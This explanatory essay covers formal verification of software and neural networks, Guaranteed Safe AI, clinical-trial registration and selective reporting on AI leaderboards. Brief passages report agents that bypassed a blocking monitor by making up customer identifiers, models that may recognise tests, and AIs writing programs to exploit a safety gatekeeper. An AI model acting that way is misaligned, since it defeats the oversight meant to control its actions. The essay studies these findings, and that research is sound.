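*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026) describes an attack on lean-zip by an agent running on Anthropic's Claude. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent then used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of strange inputs. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory faults in the verified code, but it had found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover.

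One bug was in the part that reads archive files, which no theorems covered. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes of data, and lean-zip would crash trying to reserve the memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports Lean programs while they run. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$. But 64-bit numbers start again from zero after $2^{64}-1$, so a request for $2^{64}-1$ bytes reserves only 23, and a large enough file then overwrites the memory beyond them. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this bug.

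The $3/n$ rule cannot be used here to conclude that lean-zip fails less than three times in a hundred million uses, because the runs are not independent samples of ordinary use. Fuzzing tools favour inputs that seem likely to cause trouble and build new inputs from earlier ones. The agent was also looking mainly for crashes and memory faults. Still, the same testing found bugs just outside the proved code and none inside it, which is good evidence that the proofs helped.

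### Whether a proof can be about a machine

Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether such proofs can justify confidence in a program. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use the result. They thought proofs about programs could not go through a similar process. They also predicted that a real program would never pass a verifier, because anything so large and complex is bound to have flaws.

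That prediction was wrong, as seL4 and CompCert show. A 2019 post on Lipton's own blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, relayed Yang and colleagues' praise for CompCert. The argument about social processes has lasted better. A proof checker can replace the colleagues who would have read the proof, but people still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes what the program should do. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote a *Letter to the Editor* in reply. In his comments on that letter, he credits the three with some excellent observations, but he thinks they presented a false choice between sensible engineers who ignored verification and naive enthusiasts who expected far too much of it.

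Some enthusiasts made strong claims for proof. In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), John McCarthy called a program "a mathematical object" and compared debugging to checking a theorem by trying out numbers. The philosopher James Fetzer attacked this view in *Program verification* (1988). He accepted that people can prove things about an algorithm, because it is a logical structure. But he argued that no proof could guarantee what a program will do when it runs on a computer, because that is a physical process.

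Fetzer's critics were furious. One letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused him of misrepresenting the field by claiming that it aimed to provide an absolute guarantee. In a later online exchange, he protested that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

By then the two sides were closer than their tone suggests. A correctness proof shows that a program will meet its specification if the machine behaves as the model describes. Only observation can show whether it does. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's bug in the RISC-V model and the missing limit in CompCert's description of PowerPC were both errors in such models. The developers of seL4 acknowledge that a cosmic ray could change the computer's memory and invalidate their predictions, and that there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world". The remaining dispute was mostly about whether the word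 "verification" implies more than a conditional guarantee.

Proof is still useful in practice, despite Fetzer's point, because it is easier to gain confidence in one widely used processor model than in thousands of separate programs. Engineers can test the model against real processors and then reuse it in many proofs, whereas each new program brings new bugs.

### A theorem with an agreed statement

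A proof in pure mathematics avoids most of these difficulties. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where the sum itself doesn't work. The hypothesis is that whenever $\zeta(s) = 0$, either $s$ is one of $-2, -4, -6, \ldots$ or its real part is exactly $\tfrac12$. Mathematicians had agreed on this statement for over a century without being able to prove it.

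On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Nobody had to read every line, because a proof checker verifies the steps. People only have to make sure that the final theorem is the intended statement, that the definitions are the standard ones and that the proof uses no extra assumptions.

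The checker is still a program running on a physical computer, so this proof has a trusted base too. But anyone can repeat the check on another computer, and the hypothesis is not about computers, so Fetzer's objection hardly applies. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis might have complained that 17 million lines give a mathematician little idea of *why* the hypothesis is true, but that is no reason to doubt that it is true. A version of 76,000 lines followed within days, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but even that version is far too long for most people to read.

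Program requirements are rarely that short or that widely agreed on. The abstract specification of seL4 alone has 4,900 lines, and a user might object to anything it requires or leaves out. MIT's lecture notes mention a verified file system whose specification for saving data to disk did not match what some users expected, so those users could lose work even if the proof was correct.

An AI developer might want to prove that a model never deceives its users. Even if mathematicians could prove such things about large neural networks, somebody would first have to define deception as precisely as the two clauses define sorting. Evaluators who disagree about whether misleading silence is dishonest would also disagree about that definition, and a proof could not settle their disagreement.

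## Mathematical guarantees for neural networks and AI agents

Nobody has proved that a large neural network never deceives its users, but researchers have proved more modest properties of smaller networks. Most of these proofs are about robustness, meaning that small changes to the input don't change the output. Image classifiers, which give a picture a label such as "stop sign", often lack robustness. An attacker can change the label by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

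### Proving that a label stays the same

A robustness specification requires a neural network to give the same label to every picture within a set distance of a given picture. Testing can't establish this because there are too many pictures to try. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number may go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are $3^{3072}$ possible pictures, a number with 1,466 digits.

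A verifier works with ranges of numbers instead. Imagine a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two internal units and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

An engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier first estimates that $y$ could be as high as 2. This estimate is too loose to prove the limit because it ignores that the two units are never positive together. The verifier then splits the problem. When $x$ is at least 0, $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is at most 1. When $x$ is at most 0, $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ is again at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. But a large network can have millions of units, and each split can double the work.

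The best tools in the latest verification contest use a refined version of this method. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks ranged from 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier with only 18 problems. On the main track, the winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The contest also included vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind language models. Some language models have over 180 billion parameters, but the vision transformers had at most 76,000 because the designers deliberately kept them small.

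Verifiers are part of the trusted base, and they have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the counterexample needed to support it, and one early prototype gave 955 such answers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Training a network to be robust also tends to lower its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained this way that labelled 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. A leading verifier could prove that the label would stay correct for only 66.0% of the photographs, even when each colour value changed by at most 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

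### Randomised smoothing

Another method, randomised smoothing, treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it its best-known form in 2019. The method adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and reports the most common label. The noise added to each number follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the winning label has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other label has a probability of at most $p_B$. The winner then stays the same for every picture within a distance of

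$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$.

The formula comes from the worst case. Moving the picture by a distance $d$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The winning label's probability falls the most if a straight boundary separates it from its rival and the cloud moves directly towards that boundary. The winner's probability then falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$, while the rival's rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$. The two probabilities are equal when $d = R$.

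For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$,

$$R = 0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16.$$

The tester has to estimate these probabilities by sampling. By the $3/n$ rule for tests without a failure, if 300 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.99. The samples here are independent because the tester generates the noise. But the guarantee is only that the majority vote's label stays the same. It doesn't cover the original network or show that the label is correct.

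Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1. Brightening all 3,072 values by 0.05 moves the picture by $0.05 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 2.8$, well outside the radius, although most people would call it the same picture. A change inside the radius can also alter what a picture means. In a black-and-white scan of a price, erasing a one-pixel decimal point moves the picture by at most 1, so the proof would guarantee that the program reads 1.50 and 150 the same way. Giving the same label to every picture within this distance is only a stand-in for giving the same label to every picture a person would see as the same, and it can be wrong in both directions.

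Some of the contest's problems use more natural changes. One set tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves, but the moves are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another converts several rewordings of a sentence into numerical points and tests whether the network gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box containing them. A rewording that nobody thought of may still fall outside the box.

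### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose guarantees about what an AI system does to the world. Their programme has three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

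One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates molecular structures to disease, its specification rules out sequences that could help make a pathogen, and its verifier checks that the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a set limit. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it. Checking outputs is often easier than understanding the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

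Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems, because testers may miss rare failures and a model may recognise the test. Critics mostly accept this but doubt that mathematical guarantees are feasible. A reply by one of the programme's co-authors, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques.

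**The world model.** *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules, and that nobody could measure starting conditions accurately enough. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds) says that proofs about biological harm would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

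Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan shown to be safe for $n$ steps in the model will really be safe with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Agustín Martínez Suñé similarly points out that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. These replies correct the misconception that the approach promises certainty, but somebody still has to justify the value of $\epsilon$, and Dickson's objection applies to that justification too.

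They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a verifier has to account for every relevant way things could go wrong, not just predict one route to success as an attacker does.

People are especially hard to model. Under the programme, researchers would specify a set of possible human behaviours and prove safety for all of them. A commenter on the co-author's reply asks how anybody could construct such a set for human psychology. If the set leaves out a way people can be manipulated, the proof misses that danger, but if it includes everything a person might conceivably do after reading a message, hardly any message will be provably safe.

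**The specification.** Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that an easily measured substitute may stop reflecting harm once a powerful system optimises for it. They reply that engineers can start with narrower properties, such as a DNA synthesiser's inability to make certain pathogens, and that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. That is fair, but not all of those approaches are meant to provide a guarantee, so a flaw in the statement does less damage to their claims.

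**The verifier.** In 2024, proving even simple properties of software took a lot of expert labour. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" predicted that AI would take over much of this work, and that prediction has held up well. AI agents have since verified the xv6 kernel, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, had accepted most of Dickson's specific points but expected AI's growing mathematical ability to change the conclusion. It has changed the conclusion for proofs about programs, but getting better at proofs doesn't provide a model of human biology.

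The programme's results so far are modest compared with its aims. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes an automated method that extracted the algorithm a small network had learned and rewrote it as ordinary code, which could then be proved to add any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites early successes with parts of the problem of building world models that are both learned and open to formal analysis, but still presents such models as a vision. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions don't establish that a world model is safe to act on.

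Interest in narrower guarantees is easier to find. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the field's needs with the help of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. It places formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and gives unauthorised copying of data out of a system as an example of what verification should prevent. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software but denies that it can substitute for work on AI safety.

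### Checking an agent's plan

An AI agent's plan is a sequence of actions, so some rules about it need no model of biology or psychology. For example, a company might require an agent to get approval before it makes a payment. If $a_i$ is the plan's $i$-th action, the rule is

$$a_i = \text{pay} \;\Rightarrow\; a_j = \text{approve for some } j < i.$$

If a translator leaves out "$j < i$", the rule is still well-formed but also accepts plans in which the approval comes after the payment. A verifier would then correctly prove that such a plan follows the rule. Even with "$j < i$" included, the rule allows one approval to cover a hundred payments, which the company may not have intended.

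*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that errors like these are common. On one benchmark, the language model GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were well formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model with special training reached 34.2%. The survey rates its certainty about these figures "Very Low", partly because they come from a single benchmark. GPT-4o is old, and current models may do much better, but the gap shows why checking a rule's grammar isn't enough.

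Blocking bad actions doesn't necessarily produce good results. In one study of customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as making up customer identifiers. Another system, Agent-C, steers the model towards a permitted action instead of just blocking the forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The two studies used different models and tasks, so together they only suggest that steering works better than blocking.

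In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. Verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic programming task may take hundreds. Some tools can check much larger workflows, but only when engineers have laid out every branch in advance. The survey may be incomplete, since a repeat search found ten eligible papers that the original search had missed.

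### What the impossibility results prove

Two papers from 2026 argue that no verifier can certify everything that is safe. The more careful one, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), describes an AI that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who must never let one open a locked safe. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until the safe opens. But a program that hasn't opened the safe yet may still do so later.

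One of the paper's examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote, is that no such number exists. The program is therefore safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so certifying the program would mean proving the conjecture.

Faster computers or cleverer mathematicians might settle Goldbach's conjecture, but any fixed checker that never certifies an unsafe program will fail to certify some safe program. One such program searches for the checker's certificate that the program itself is safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the checker issued that certificate, the program would find it and open the safe, making the certificate false. A checker that never certifies an unsafe program therefore can't issue it, so the program never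 opens the safe and is safe but uncertified.

A time limit removes the logical obstacle, because the gatekeeper can run each program for the full limit, such as an hour, and see what happens. However, Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must run for roughly the whole limit on some programs.

It is still possible to prove things about particular programs, such as that a sorting routine works for every list. The theorem rules out a checker that approves *every* safe program and no unsafe one, but a gatekeeper can reject any program that comes without a proof. It will reject some safe programs, but the AI can then submit a simpler one that does the same job. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle came mainly from programs designed to exploit it. An AI might write such programs, but a gatekeeper that rejects whatever it can't verify would not let them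 through.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) instead uses a string's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The paper proves that, for large enough $n$, a fixed formal system can't prove that any particular string both complies with a policy and has complexity above $n$. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs for one about such a string and then print that string, contradicting its high complexity.

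Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all the complex cases that comply doesn't follow from this. One counterexample is a policy that every answer must begin with a zero. Half of all possible answers comply, most of them are highly complex, and a verifier can certify each one by checking its first digit. The verifier can't prove in general that an answer is complex, but it doesn't need to do so to enforce the policy.

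### Stating what "harmless" means

More computing power should let verifiers handle larger networks and longer plans, and AI can write proofs that would take people years. AI could also catch errors in translating what people want into formal rules, by producing a plan that a rule accepts and asking the rule's author whether it should be accepted. These are engineering problems, and so is much of the work on world models, because two toxicologists who disagree about a molecule can agree on an experiment that would settle the question.

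Defining harm is a conceptual problem. Dalrymple and colleagues list several applications, including a household robot that must ensure no harm comes to people. Suppose an elderly man with heart disease asks it for a glass of whisky. His doctor wants the specification to count any avoidable medical risk as harm, while his daughter thinks overruling a competent adult in his own home is a harm too. With a perfect model of his heart and a perfect verifier, engineers could build one robot that provably meets the doctor's definition and another that provably meets the daughter's.

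Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. This could show the doctor and the daughter where they disagree, perhaps only over the second glass, but they would still have to decide which robot to buy. For society as a whole, Dalrymple and colleagues want people to decide through collective deliberation which risks are acceptable.

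## Drug trials and hidden results: what registration changed

Nobody can prove from a model of the human body that a medicine works, so drug regulators rely on experiments. A 1962 law made these compulsory in the United States. Before then, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Then thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The scandal revived a stalled drug bill in Congress, and the resulting law required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug was effective, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". In practice this came to mean randomised trials, blinded where possible. Randomisation stopped doctors from giving the new drug to the patients most likely to recover, and blinding stopped hopes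 for the drug from influencing reports of improvement.

Neither technique affects what a company does with its results. It can run six flawless trials and publish the two that went well.

### The regulator's files and the journals

Studies that find no effect often go unpublished, which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case, a field in which no treatment works. The journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95% sit in researchers' drawers.

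Measuring the problem requires a complete list of trials, including the failures. The FDA has one for each drug it approves, because companies send it their plans before the trials begin and must report all the results. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews, Rosenthal and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published.

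| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51%. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The drugs still did better than placebo on the full evidence, so selective publication had exaggerated a real benefit. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing articles or journals had rejected them.

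### Choosing the best of several outcomes

The 11 failed trials that appeared as successes are a different problem from the 22 that never appeared. A trial usually measures several outcomes, such as mood, sleep and anxiety, and its authors can lead with whichever improved. Suppose that a drug does nothing, and that researchers test $k$ independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold. The chance that at least one looks significant is

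$$1 - 0.95^k,$$

which is 5% for one outcome, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

Half of these flukes would make the drug look harmful. A company looking only for benefits would have a chance of $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or about 22%, of finding at least one false benefit among ten outcomes. Real outcomes also overlap. For example, people who sleep better tend to feel less anxious. This overlap lowers the chance further, but it is still well above the 2.5% for a single outcome.

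A reader who knows the number of outcomes tested, $k$, can correct for it. With ten outcomes, a significance threshold of 0.5% for each brings the overall chance of a fluke back to about 5%. The harm comes from hiding $k$. Preregistration prevents this by having researchers publicly commit to a study's outcomes and analysis before they know the results.

The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would require trials to be registered in advance, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, sponsors covered by the law must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of its primary completion date.

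### Heart trials before and after 2000

Large heart trials began finding benefits much less often at about the time the registry opened. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 drug and supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. All the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

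In 12 of the later trials, a heart-related outcome other than the main one improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Later trials might have compared their drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using placebos barely changed (60% before and 64% after). Industry helped fund or supply 23 of the 25 later trials, but if its involvement had any effect, it should have produced more successes. A shortage of promising new drugs is also unlikely to be the cause, because the FDA had already approved the treatments. But Kaplan and Irvin couldn't rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for any treatment to help. The institute had also become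 more involved in running its trials.

A shift to harder targets doesn't explain much of the fall. More of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events instead of measurements such as blood pressure, but even among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables that counted such events, successes fell from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

The dates are a bigger problem for the registration explanation. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry didn't yet exist. Registering them partway through could have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it couldn't have influenced the original plans. Very large trials also fail often in general. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 very large trials favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. It probably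 contributed, but we can't tell how much from 55 trials with a single changeover date.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) provided more direct evidence on reporting by repeating the antidepressant study's comparison for four newer drugs with 30 trials. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, 7 (47%) appeared as failures, compared with 11% of such trials for the older drugs (4 of 37; the original paper counted 3 of 36). Journals exaggerated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

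Six of the remaining trials never appeared, and five of those tested the same drug, vilazodone, so a different decision about that drug could have changed the 47% a great deal. The last two appeared only in a combined article, which also used a different method from the one originally planned for handling patients who dropped out. The combined result was significant by the new method but not by the planned one. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused much of it anyway.

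### Checking articles against the registry

A registered outcome is useful only if somebody compares it with the published one. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. They accepted any change that the trial researchers had declared, because there can be good reasons to change an outcome.

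Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without saying they were new. These discrepancies don't mean that the 58 trials reached false conclusions. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that switching outcomes had favoured significant results in about half of the trials where researchers could check.

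The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a guideline that requires authors to declare such changes, but they published only 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

The team analysed trial authors' replies in a second *COMPare* paper (2019), and some of the replies raised real disagreements about what registration requires. Investigators on a blood-pressure trial argued that they had fixed their outcomes before anyone unblinded the data. They had a point, since nobody can pick the winning outcome without knowing which patients got the drug. But outsiders can check the date on a registry entry, not who had seen the data. This trial also had several conflicting sets of outcomes on file.

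Another team had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years. Goldacre and colleagues counted each time point as an outcome and found 21 that nobody had specified before the trial began. The trial team replied that the same measurement at different times should not count as separate outcomes. The two teams therefore disagreed about how to count $k$ in the formula for false positives.

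In 2026 the FDA reported that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the reporting law had no results in the registry. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The agency can fine offenders up to \$10,000 a day, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, but its public list of noncompliance notices showed only eight notices since 2021 and no fines. In October 2026 the FDA sent letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

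Companies seem to comply better when the FDA asks for a particular study. RAPS's *Study* describes research on studies that companies were required to do, or agreed to do, after a drug's approval. Companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results.

### Twenty-seven private models

AI developers can also measure many things and publish the best. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard on which visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores using a relative of the formula in item response theory, with a rival model in place of a question. If two models have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, then

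$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many versions of a model on the site under false names before choosing which to release. In the three months leading up to Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions and Google tested 10. The site didn't publish the scores of versions that the developers dropped. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

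*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the scores of two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted to LMArena's leaderboard to test the effect of luck. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores' margins of error overlap. They do, but a developer who can choose to publish only the higher score benefits from that error.

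The margins in that test imply a standard error of about 11 points. Among 27 identical copies, the highest-scoring one would on average score about two standard errors too high, or 22 points, which is enough to raise an expected win rate from 50% to 53%. LMArena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to a smaller standard error. Singh and colleagues also ran simulations, but their paper reports the results inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena argues that such figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the scores vary.

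New votes correct for luck, because a model that scored well by chance will do worse with the next set of voters. LMArena therefore promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough new votes had come in. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, applies this to every model that appeared on the site before being released. It also provides a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues complained that 205 models had disappeared from the contests without notice.

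Arena did not adopt the paper's main recommendation, to publish every score permanently. Developers may still test several versions and get the results privately. Arena knows how many versions each developer has tried, just as the FDA knows how many trials a company has run, but its policy doesn't require it to publish the number.

If one of the 27 versions really is better at pleasing Arena's visitors, new votes won't remove its advantage. The Decoder quotes LMArena's operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. Singh and colleagues think developers may learn to please these voters without making their models better in general. When they trained a model on data from the site, its win rate on an automated test based on Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that this test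 uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so it is weak evidence about human votes.

The concern became more concrete with Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said in April 2025 that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the version that people could download. The FDA would take serious action against a drug company that tested one pill and sold another.

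Better statistics can show how much of a lead is due to luck, but not whether a model that people prefer in a short anonymous contest is better, because that depends on what the leaderboard is for.

### Registration for tests that anyone can repeat

A drug trial is hard to hide completely because it needs patients, doctors and usually a regulator's permission, but an AI developer can privately run a benchmark a hundred times on its own computers. It could then register a plan, run the benchmark once more and report the success it expected. This is much harder to do with a drug trial registered before it enrols patients, because the results don't exist yet. Registering AI evaluations would offer similar protection only if the developer had no access to the questions, or if somebody else ran the test.

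Selective reporting is much easier to expose for a public model than for a drug trial. An outsider can retest the model in a few days, whereas repeating a heart trial takes years.

Outsiders need to know what the developer did, but reports often leave this out. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) drew 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice and used them to design a standard record for test results. They then applied it to about 102,000 published results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results.

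The stakes are higher when the test concerns weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Drawing on the example of CONSORT and preregistration, they ask developers to state, among other things:

- which results would show that the model does or does not have a dangerous capability;
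- how many times they ran the test, and how uncertain the score is;
- which safeguards were active, since a model that refuses to answer may look less capable than it is;
- what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered this in advance.

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The FDA had similar access to trial results that the public never saw.

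Both projects mostly treat the weaknesses of AI evaluation as failures of disclosure. Reuel and colleagues' framework includes questions about what a test is meant to measure and how its makers checked its validity, but the makers' answers may still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard concerns the quality of reporting, not of the tests themselves.

### Registering the wrong outcome

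SANDS, a trial in Native Americans with diabetes, was one of the two successes among Kaplan and Irvin's later trials. Its registered main outcome was the thickness of an artery wall in the neck, and the treatment improved it. Deaths and cardiovascular events did not differ between the groups, and the treated patients had significantly more adverse events. The researchers had named this outcome in advance and reported it, so an auditor comparing the article with the registry would have found no discrepancy in it. But artery thickness is only a surrogate endpoint, and researchers can register a surrogate as easily as they can register survival.

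A developer could make the same mistake even with a perfect STREAM report. Suppose the developer registers in advance that it will consider a model unable to help make a biological weapon if the model scores below 40% on a set of written questions. The model scores 31%, and the developer publishes every run. A biologist objects that the hard part of making a weapon is the laboratory work, and that a model could guide a novice through that work even if it scored poorly on the questions.

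The registration shows that the developer didn't choose the 40% threshold after seeing the score. To answer the biologist, the developer would need a different test, such as a trial of whether novices with the model do better at harmless laboratory work than novices without it. The developer and the biologist would still have to agree on how large an improvement would count as dangerous.

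## A heart-drug trial and the problem of surrogate endpoints

The diabetes treatment in SANDS improved a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured outcome used in place of the one that matters, without preventing deaths. Some treatments improve a surrogate endpoint and increase deaths. In the 1980s American doctors prescribed two drugs that were good at calming irregular heartbeats, and a trial then found that patients on them died more than twice as often as patients on placebo.

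### Why doctors suppressed extra heartbeats

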